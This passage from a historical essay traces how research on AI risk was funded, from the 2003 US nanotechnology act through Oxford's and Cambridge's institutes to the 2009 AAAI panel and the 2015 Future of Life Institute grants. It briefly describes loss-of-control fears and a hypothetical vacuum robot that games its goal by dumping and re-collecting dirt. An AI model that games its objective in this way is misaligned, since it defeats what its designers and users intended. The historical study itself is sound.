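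Several of the members who spoke seemed more worried about public opinion than about robots, and seemed to justify the research as a way to reassure the public. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled what distrust had done to nuclear power and genetically modified food, and did not want scientists simply to tell people "Trust us. It is safe." Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, hoped that research on societal concerns would blunt the "scare-mongering tactics" of groups opposed to the technology. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not fear that tiny robots would turn the world into "gray goo", but he still wanted the research.

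The four witnesses disagreed about which future to study. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who later helped start the Singularity Summit, was the most confident. In his written statement, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he argued that information technologies double in capability roughly every year. He expected that by the 2020s computers would have more capacity than the human brain and engineers would be finishing copying its design. He rejected Joy's proposal to give up dangerous fields of research, saying that enforcing it would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. He cited computer viruses as a reassuring example, because defenders had kept them a mere nuisance without regulation.

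Langdon Winner, a political scientist, thought the comparison with computer viruses was poor, because a virus stays inside computers while new nanomaterials would enter bodies and the environment. He objected mainly to the goal itself, asking why the public should pay to produce "an eventual race of post-humans", and he expected people to be profoundly distressed when they heard of it. He was also suspicious of paying professional ethicists to study the matter, arguing that bioethicists rarely say "no", and he warned the committee against passing a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He preferred panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries.

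Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, wanted the money to go to materials already in use. Cosmetics contained particles small enough to enter cells, and hardly anyone had studied what they did there. She noted that self-replicating robots were not among the government's technical goals for nanotechnology, and argued that scenarios several decades away were too uncertain to study accurately.

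Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted advanced nanotechnology. To settle part of the dispute, she sensibly asked for a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing, the building of products atom by atom, would put their technical cases to unbiased physicists. The final law ordered a feasibility study of "molecular self-assembly", which is not quite the same as molecular manufacturing, but no such study of superhuman AI.

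Sherman then turned to intelligence, which he called "the most explosive thing in the universe". He compared the arrival of a new kind of mind to the meeting of Neanderthals and Cro-Magnons, and asked each witness how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin said 45, and Winner said, "I hope never." Peterson said 25 to 30, and was surprised that anyone in Congress had asked.

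These answers are poor forecasts because Sherman had asked the witnesses to shout out a number, and to make it far enough away that nobody would hold them to it. Still, Colvin, the witness most wary of distant speculation, gave a date within the lifetime of many people alive in 2003. She did not call such a future impossible, but doubted that studying it so early would be useful.

### The amendment and its reasons

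The bill that Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced in February did not mention AI. Its text, in the House Committee on Science's *Compilation of Markups* (2004), refers only to "societal and ethical concerns". The committee met to amend it on 1 May. As Semiconductor Digest reported in *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), members accepted an amendment by Sherman clarifying that the research on societal concerns included the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". They rejected his other proposal, to reserve 5% of the research budget for work on social and ethical implications.

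Sherman explained his position in *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), in The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. He mainly argued that "the Einsteins out there" owed the public more time to prepare than Einstein's warning about nuclear weapons had allowed. Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, and within a decade the United States had used nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had acquired them. Sherman also thought that one of humanity's last significant choices might be whether a genetically engineered organism or a computer would replace it as the dominant species, and he asked whether people would play soccer with a hypothetical 900-pound creature with two brains.

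Sherman was concerned with machines that were "self-aware and ambitious", and he was not sure that computer engineers could ever build one. He thought genetic engineers had a head start, because living things already have both qualities. Bostrom illustrated a different worry the same year with his paperclip-making machine, which need not be self-aware. So the clause named superhuman AI, but its sponsor was thinking mainly about what might succeed humanity, and hardly at all about how to make a machine do what its designers intend.

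The House passed the amended bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's summary of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP 2003) reported that the debate lasted almost three hours and centred on possible effects on society. Hall again set aside some concerns as belonging to "the realm of science fiction" (Congressional Record 2003), and again argued that openness about risks would help the technology succeed. The final version, which replaced "nonhuman intelligence" with "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", passed the Senate on 18 November and the House two days later.

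Members supported the bill because they wanted jobs, medical advances and American leadership in a market that the National Science Foundation expected to reach $1 trillion, so the wide support is not evidence of wide concern about AI. A member who found Sherman's amendment silly had little reason to oppose it, since it added a topic to a research programme without raising the cost.

### Where the money went

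The defeat of the 5% proposal is more revealing than the success of the AI clause, because the proposal would have cost money. The House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $118 million. Under the final law, it would have been about $184 million over four years. The proposal had a respectable precedent in the Human Genome Project, which had devoted 3 to 5% of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions. Kurzweil recommended a similar share for nanotechnology.

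Recent experience supported a fixed share. In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. In findings that the House Committee on Science reprinted for the hearing, the National Academy of Sciences blamed the scheme's design, which made social scientists compete with physicists and engineers for the same grants before review committees that included no social scientists. Boehlert raised the idea of setting aside "maybe five percent" when he questioned Colvin. At the May meeting, however, he told the committee that the precise amount was one of several "relatively minor issues".

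The Senate's original bill, in the Congressional Record (2003) for 18 November, proposed a centre for societal, ethical and legal questions at $5 million a year. The final law kept a centre, under the name "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center", but set no budget for it.

In 2005 the National Science Foundation founded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, one at Arizona State University with about $6.2 million over five years and one at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with about $5 million. Together they received roughly $2.2 million a year, while the law authorised the foundation to spend $385 million on nanotechnology in 2005. As part of the societal effort, agencies also paid for research on health and the environment. Superhuman AI was not the main subject of either centre, though researchers at Arizona State studied human enhancement, the other example in Sherman's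 clause.

The law mentioned superhuman AI but gave it no budget. Any smaller sums spent on the topic would be hard to trace, because the U.S. Congress required an annual account of spending on societal concerns, but agencies could report a single total that covered everything from toxicology to citizens' panels.

### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann turned a complaint much like Colvin's into a general argument. His paper *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* examines a kind of sentence common in writing on future technology. Put in this form, Sherman's clause would become *if* nanotechnology gives us machines more intelligent than people, *then* we must decide now how to live with them. The first half describes a possibility, and the second half makes a demand on people today as if that possibility were already a fact. Nordmann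 argued that the imagined future then draws attention away from the present, and that ethicists who pursue it waste a society's limited supply of ethical concern.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, ethicists should work on what is most valuable, which need not be what is current or most likely. Her reply resembles the argument from stakes and has the same weakness, because it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

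Nordmann's argument is most convincing against people who forget the "if", such as anyone who accepted Kurzweil's claim to Congress that a myriad of nanoscale technologies were "inevitable". But people can prepare for an event without believing it is certain. A city's flood drill is worthwhile if a flood is reasonably likely and practice helps. The second condition was harder for Sherman's clause to meet, because in 2003 nobody knew how a superhuman AI would work. The systems that later alarmed governments learned from data and ran on more or less conventional chips, so a research programme on atom-by-atom manufacturing would have prepared people for a different technology.

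The events of 2003 offer little support for Nordmann's other claim, that speculation takes resources away from present problems. Sherman's ally on the 5% proposal was Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Colvin's centre and whose interests were much more practical. Their set-aside could have paid for studies of both nanoparticles and superhuman minds. People with either concern were on the same side of that vote, which they lost. Talk of two-brained footballers may have made the proposal easier to reject, but members also had an ordinary budgetary objection to fixing the amount in advance.

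British roboticists made an objection like Nordmann's to their own government. In December 2006 its Horizon Scanning Centre, which looked for issues that might matter decades later, released a large collection of short papers on the future. According to one, robots might become intelligent enough within 20 to 50 years for people to demand legal rights for them, perhaps with duties such as paying taxes. The following spring several roboticists, including Owen Holland, Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey, criticised the quality of the public debate about robots. They considered robot rights a distraction from more immediate questions, such as how far to trust autonomous machines with weapons or the care of elderly people. Their criticism was a problem for anyone who hoped to fund work on the distant future of AI, because a cautious funder would look for the endorsement of experts like these.

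## Oxford and Cambridge: funding AI risk inside universities, 2005–2018

Universities could give speculative work on AI some of the standing it lacked. In the 2011 discussion under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, one sceptic offered to pay the Singularity Institute $10 for every peer-reviewed paper on AI safety, and doubted having to pay even once in fifty years. Carl Shulman replied that donors could also give to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which could hire academics more easily because it was part of Oxford, and could lend the university's prestige to the work. The disadvantage was that other academics had a say in whom FHI hired.

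Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. Much of the public information about its finances comes from Anders Sandberg, a researcher who joined in 2006 and wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and that FHI began with none of these.

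### James Martin's gift

FHI could start because one rich man, James Martin, did not share those preferences. He had studied physics at Oxford, worked for IBM and made a fortune from textbooks, videos and five-day computing seminars for business executives. In June 2005 he gave the university £60 million ($100 million) for a school to study the problems of the twenty-first century, and FHI became one of its institutes. Martin complained that university researchers had become too specialised (Guinnessy, 2005, *Oxford tackles the future*).

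Martin traced his decision to the morning after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he was due to address several thousand executives in Hong Kong. He had rewritten his talk overnight, but when he insisted on questions, someone finally asked about licence management in IBM's new operating system. He told The Independent (*The $100 man*, 2011) that he realised then that he had to turn from the computer industry to human survival.

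AI was at most a small part of what worried Martin. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, listed the school's concerns in *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*. They included climate change, inequality, food shortages, war, influenza, volcanoes and "rapid technological change", but not AI by name. In 2011 Martin predicted a famine that might kill more than a billion people by mid-century. His justification was a very general form of the preparation argument, so FHI only had to convince him that somebody at Oxford should be thinking about the long term, not that AI was dangerous. Sandberg recalls that Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and championed it on his visits.

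The school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £190,000 a year. That was 6% of the £3 million a year the school started with. Shulman put the cost of a researcher at about $200,000 for two years, including travel and overheads. At that price the grant would have paid for three researchers, the number FHI employed in its early years, not counting Bostrom.

### Paying the bills with other subjects

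FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the EU funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics of using medical technology to improve healthy people. According to the CORDIS record, the partners, led from Bristol, covered cognition, mood, sporting performance and longer life. AI does not appear in the record. FHI and its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, handled cognition. Sandberg writes that they tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions that really interested them.

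Human enhancement was one of three lines of work that Bostrom named in a speech at FHI's founding, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. The others were global catastrophic risks and methods for thinking about big questions. By 2011 FHI's most cited article was a paper on cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg. The institute moved away from the subject from about 2010, after its members came to think that AI and catastrophic risks mattered more.

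The insurer Amlin came to FHI with a commercial problem and paid it £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study it. Insurers use complex models to estimate their losses from catastrophes such as hurricanes, and many firms use the same models. An error in one firm's private model may cause that firm to fail, but an error in a shared model may lead all the firms that rely on it to set their prices too low and then be unable to pay after the same storm. Amlin's head of underwriting modelling told Leader's Edge (2015) that something similar had happened with subprime mortgages, when defaults went far beyond the range of the models and the whole market fell at once. The research mainly produced a scorecard for this kind of risk and a white paper, which drew on 30 academics and practitioners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models*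 (2015).

Amlin was paying for work useful to insurers and did not need an opinion about superintelligence. The project still had some connection with FHI's own interests. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg had already examined how mistakes affect estimates of very small risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. Suppose physicists calculate that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. A mistake is then a million times more likely than the disaster, so the calculated figure is a poor guide to the real risk. Sandberg still thought the insurance work "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

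The table gives FHI's main funding, mostly from Sandberg's figures.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3 million | Long-term questions about humanity |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2 million | Social effects of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million | Errors in shared insurance models |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million | Various |
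| 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million | Alternatives to the precautionary principle |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Reserves and new staff |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3 million | Expansion, including AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity |

Sandberg attributes 60% of the funding up to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. The first four rows, which total about £4.2 million, fit that split. But the shares add up to 100% without any European money, so they leave out ENHANCE and probably cover only the core budget.

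The Martin School and Amlin grants made up four-fifths of that budget, and AI risk did not appear in their stated purposes. The second Martin School grant was for research on "future transformative technologies", a phrase that could cover both superintelligence and office software. The grant's best-known result was an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that automation might threaten 47% of American jobs.

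### What the funding did to the research

Sandberg writes that FHI's staff felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible". They sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed a record they would recognise. Few people could build such a record in AI risk, which had hardly any journals or university posts. Hiring a senior researcher from outside philosophy was nearly impossible.

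The institute was productive by academic standards, publishing 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. But a prospective donor in the 2011 discussion noticed that only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be working on AI risk, and guessed that much less than half of any extra donation would go to that subject. A member of FHI replied that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced the institute to do some less relevant work. The member added that it would be unfortunate if private donors then held that work against the institute. Another commenter guessed that FHI gained one researcher as useful as Sandberg or Ord for every two or three people it hired.

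Both accounts come from insiders, and they are not independent, because Sandberg's report quotes the 2011 comment. The comment was also an appeal for money, so its writer had a reason to stress the drawbacks of academic grants. The complaint is plausible, since ENHANCE did require work on enhancement. But Sandberg's budget doesn't list academic grants separately, so it can't show how much time they took up.

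Academic constraints also had advantages. Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for publishing little and having few impressive endorsements, and both criticisms applied less to FHI. When AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, FHI's members began to publish at AI conferences, where those researchers could judge the work.

### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*

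In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate project. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference it held in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new AI company, spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. A study group discussed the work in progress and wrote its own papers. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014.

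Much of the book's argument was already familiar to readers of LessWrong. In 2011 Shulman described the unfinished work as an academic book that "pretty comprehensively" summarised the thinking of people around the Singularity Institute. The biggest change was the standing of the author and publisher. A donor or civil servant could hardly justify a decision by citing a self-taught writer's blog posts, but could cite an Oxford professor's book from a university press without first mastering the argument. Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed the book, and it helped to change Karnofsky's mind about the importance of AI risk.

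Publication by a university press is evidence that academics thought a book worth publishing, but not that its forecasts are right. The book's influence is also hard to separate from that of other events. FHI's income rose substantially after the book's success, as Sandberg says, but AI was also improving quickly in those years, and a less prestigious book might have found readers too.

### The larger grants

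In 2015 the European Research Council awarded Bostrom €2 million for a project on the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that society should hold back from a technology that might do grave harm until scientists know whether it will. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom had two objections to the principle. First, the research needed to settle the question can itself be dangerous, as with some experiments in geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Second, the principle does not account for moral uncertainty, although many decisions depend more on what people owe to future generations than on the remaining scientific questions.

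Bostrom's team planned to borrow from voting theory to weigh competing moral views, and to combine the result with methods for handling scientific ignorance. They would then test the approach on geoengineering, on biotechnology that could also serve as a weapon, and on "automation and machine intelligence". AI was part of only one of the three case studies, so a reviewer could approve the project without finding superintelligence at all likely. The description in the CORDIS record also presents the dangers as other people's claims, beginning its account of them with "It has been claimed", although Bostrom had just published a book about one of them.

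Open Philanthropy did not need this kind of translation. In March 2017 it recommended £1,620,452 for FHI, whose income was then about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were hard to predict. FHI planned to add £1 million of this to its reserves of about £327,000, so that they would cover sixteen months instead of four. It could then offer jobs without waiting to hear about another grant, which would make it less dependent on academic funders.

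The case for the grant rested heavily on Bostrom. Nick Beckstead, who investigated it, considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI to date, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017). But Beckstead had his own ties to FHI, having co-written a report for it with Bostrom and others in 2014. The foundation also published its doubts. Other funders already paid for Bostrom's own work, and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance, so extra money might achieve much less than earlier money had. The foundation also thought FHI had limited technical skill in machine learning.

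Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures, promised up to £13.3 million in 2018, about three times FHI's core funding from 2005 to 2016. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the gift as the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The donors committed £6 million at the start and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. The funding gave FHI the freedom to start a two-year programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. At its peak, FHI had around 40 staff.

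### Respectability at Cambridge

Oxford's institute began with a gift, but Cambridge announced its centre before the centre had long-term funding or premises. In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Price had met Tallinn by chance. Tallinn told him that, when he felt pessimistic, he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

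In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price admitted that some of these ideas could seem like science fiction. He argued that if the risks were real, it was an added danger that "sociological reasons" kept serious researchers away from them, and he hoped that Cambridge could give the subject "academic respectability". The founders also treated uncertainty as a reason to act, writing in a statement that appears in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* that the difficulty of assessing the risks was itself a cause for concern, given the stakes. That is a fair argument for a modest study, since research can reduce the uncertainty. But, like the argument from stakes, it gives a funder no basis for choosing among dangers or deciding how much to spend.

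Cambridge's name did not immediately make the subject respectable. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre would, "believe it or not", study a robot takeover "Terminator style". Tallinn paid for the first lectures, workshops and fundraising. FHI and CSER applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk", according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post by CSER's acting manager. CSER also recruited eminent advisers, including Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers.

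The larger success came in December 2015, when the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CSER had developed the proposal but gave the new centre a broader subject than its own. According to the official announcement, the centre would study the effects of AI "both short and long term", from autonomous weapons and drones to machines more intelligent than people.

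Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director and previously FHI's administrator, told readers already worried about AI that its safe long-term development would be at the new centre's core (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). The two descriptions are compatible, but each emphasised what its audience was likely to care about.

The Trust chose this centre as one of four new ones in a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking", and its director, Gordon Marshall, hardly mentioned AI. Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* quotes him as calling the four centres an investment in "discovery-led research" when money for scholarship was short, and a vote of confidence in British researchers. So it was mainly the applicants who linked the near-term and long-term questions. The Trust accepted the combination, but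 its public statements don't show which half it found more persuasive.

The combination was sensible for a cautious funder because studies of drones would be useful even if superintelligence never came. This partly answers Nordmann's complaint that speculation draws attention away from the present. But researchers might drift towards the nearer questions, which are easier to study. Ó hÉigeartaigh also stressed that a ten-year grant and about ten new research posts would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field. FHI, by contrast, usually offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them.

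### The closure of FHI

FHI left much of the £13.3 million unspent. The Faculty of Philosophy, which administered the institute, had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising. Leading researchers and many junior ones left. In 2021 FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, moved out of the university and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

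FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement, which the journalist Tom Ough quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that appears in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. He pointed out that a philosophy faculty administered his researchers, though most of them were by then not philosophers. Sandberg recalls that it once took 308 emails, an amount of work that an administrator named "one Oxford", to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

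Sandberg also blames the institute itself for neglecting university politics, sending messages that colleagues elsewhere in Oxford took badly, and keeping an informal structure after it had grown too large for one. The Timelines Wiki chronology links the closure to a 2023 controversy over a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s and for which he apologised. The controversy may have influenced the faculty's final decision, but it can't have caused the freeze, which began three years earlier.

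Oxford's public statement called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. In *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor compared the university to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". The dates are consistent with this, since the faculty had housed the institute for years while it was small and froze its hiring two years after the record donation. But without Oxford's account, outsiders can't tell whether the faculty objected to FHI's size, its conduct or its subject.

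## AI scientists: the 2009 AAAI panel and the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants

Oxford and Cambridge could lend their prestige to speculative AI risk, but their philosophers and astronomers could not vouch for the computer science. Funders had good reason to ask AI researchers whether machines might escape human control. Prominent researchers in the field discussed the question in 2009 and again in 2015. In 2009 they mostly wanted to reassure the public, and no research fund followed. In 2015 they called for new research in an open letter, and within days a donor offered $10 million for it.

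### A panel to answer public fears

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members included Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford. AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that might equal or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about losing control of such machines.

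These concerns came mostly from outside the field. Ray Kurzweil's books had made the Singularity famous, and a film was coming out. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz complained that "technologists are replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture. He had felt that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because people were becoming so worried about intelligent machines.

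The panel divided into three groups, which worked by email and telephone for several months. David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist, led the group on the pace of progress and loss of control. The other two covered shorter-term problems and legal and ethical questions. In February 2009, nineteen members met for a weekend at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA.

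The chairs chose the site partly for that association, but did not think the two situations were alike. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, after sudden advances that called for quick decisions. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI was making "relatively graceful" progress, and that many in the field found its pace disappointing. Some panellists thought only non-experts saw any urgency.

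Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They recommended telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But their report gives no probability and no argument for the scepticism. They called it an interim report, and AAAI's page on the panel lists no fuller one.

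The panel's members disagreed more than this summary suggests. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer-science blog, reports that McAllester, who had led the group on loss of control, told another computer scientist that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, possibly within a couple of decades. Some members wanted researchers to define an "intelligence explosion" more precisely so that they could study how likely it was. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University left the meeting more inclined to speak out, though mainly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies were collecting.

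The panellists also agreed that better methods of "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable. They were calling for safety research although they did not expect a catastrophe. However, the panel had no grants to award, and the report does not mention a budget.

Reassuring the public can justify this kind of attention because experts who think a danger is remote need only a few months of volunteers' time to explain their reasons. Paul Berg, the chemist who had organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opinions hardened, as had happened with genetically modified food. Members of Congress had given the same practical reason for studying nanotechnology early.

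The experts' interest in the outcome weakened this approach. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, describes the panel as a "technocratic move" to keep the issue in researchers' hands. He quotes a summary of the panel's work that urged AI researchers to take the lead on moral and legal questions "(and not leave it to others!)". None of this shows that the panel was wrong about the risk, and AI researchers did know the technology best. But the interim report contained little that would have changed the mind of an outsider who already suspected them of protecting their field.

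### A century of study at Stanford

Horvitz thought the subject too large for one meeting, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which he and his wife, Mary, endowed. A standing committee would appoint a new panel every five years to report on how AI was affecting people and society.

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), the memo that set out the study's purpose, lists eighteen possible topics, including loss of control, but gives no figure for the endowment. Horvitz asked whether disasters from loss of control were possible, how they might come about and what research could make them less likely. He then clearly stated the reassurance argument: "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Research might calm people by showing that the feared outcome was infeasible, or it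 might help to prevent it, so sceptics and believers could support the same study.

Under the heading of communication, Horvitz also asked whether premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable AI research. He expected delays in bringing useful AI to hospitals, schools and cars to do more harm than the applications people were worried about.

The study's first report came out in September 2016. Peter Stone, who had served on the 2009 panel, chaired the panel that wrote it. The new panel looked mainly at life in a typical North American city in 2030. Its members found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. They wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to soon. But they recommended more public and private money for research on AI's effects on society.

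The panel's conclusion about imminent threats was reasonable, but most of the people seeking money to study AI risk had not called the threat imminent. Bostrom, for example, argued that the work had to start long before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence. The panel looked fourteen years ahead, and its rejection of newspaper stories about killer robots did not answer his argument.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

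The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 as a volunteer organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges".

Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for the institute, that the 2009 Asilomar panel had seen no great urgency and had found outsiders' warnings alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could plan and reason but could not reliably see or hear. Neural networks trained with far more data and computing power had begun to fill that gap, which most of the field had not predicted. Selman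 added that there was still no consensus about what to do.

A scientific society that wanted to answer alarming claims convened the 2009 panel, while the hosts in Puerto Rico already thought the danger deserved more work. Some of the difference in outcomes may therefore reflect who chose the participants.

On 11 January the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had already signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The later list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind. It also includes at least eight members of the 2009 panel, among them both chairs. More than 8,000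 people had signed by October.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, announced on 15 January that he would give the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. He cited the views of experts as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. "I agree with them".

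Musk was worried about AI before the researchers signed the letter. In October 2014 he had suggested that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He was also an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had attended the Puerto Rico conference, as CSER (2015) reported. The letter therefore probably did not persuade him of the danger, but it gave him a public reason for his donation that did not rely on his own judgment of AI. It also showed that there were researchers who might use the money.

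### What "robust and beneficial" meant

The letter succeeded partly because signing it required agreement on so little. Signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and could bring great benefits, that it was important to avoid "potential pitfalls", and that researchers could start on concrete problems at once. Hardly any engineer would object to even its most demanding line, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

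The letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or an intelligence explosion, and it does not describe AI as dangerous. People could sign it without believing that machines would ever match human intelligence. LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky could both sign it, although they disagreed about almost everything to do with the risk. Musk said the signatories thought "AI safety" was important, which was fair if the term meant making AI reliable, but they had not endorsed his fear about human survival.

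The longer document attached to the letter goes further. Its authors, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with short-term questions about jobs, law, privacy and autonomous weapons. They then divided the technical work into four parts, which apply equally well to a self-driving car and a superintelligence:

- Verification asks whether engineers have built the system right. A proof of this kind has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ".
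- Validity asks whether they have built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can satisfy its requirement perfectly by emptying its bin on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again.
- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong after they have switched it on.

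The vacuum cleaner fails in the same way as Bostrom's paperclip machine, so the paper could present long-term safety as a continuation of ordinary engineering. Its section on long-term research returns to verification and adds harder problems, such as how to check a system that rewrites itself many times.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified long-term research by arguing that few people would say with great confidence that AI has a negligible chance of surpassing humans at most cognitive tasks. It noted that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The probability only had to be non-negligible to justify the research, it argued, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance.

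This argument is more restrained than the Singularity Institute's case for eight lives per dollar, because the sum requested is modest and the argument does not rely on a minute probability. But the Rutherford example is selective. Herbert Simon's prediction that machines would do any human work by 1985 is an equally good warning against overestimating progress. The comparison with insurance is also imperfect, because an insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down. A homeowner can therefore judge whether the premium is fair, and the policy will certainly pay out after a fire. Nobody knew how likely the AI catastrophe was or whether the research would help prevent it. A funder can't use the insurance comparison, or the Cambridge founders' argument from uncertainty, to decide how much to spend.

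### Overpopulation on Mars

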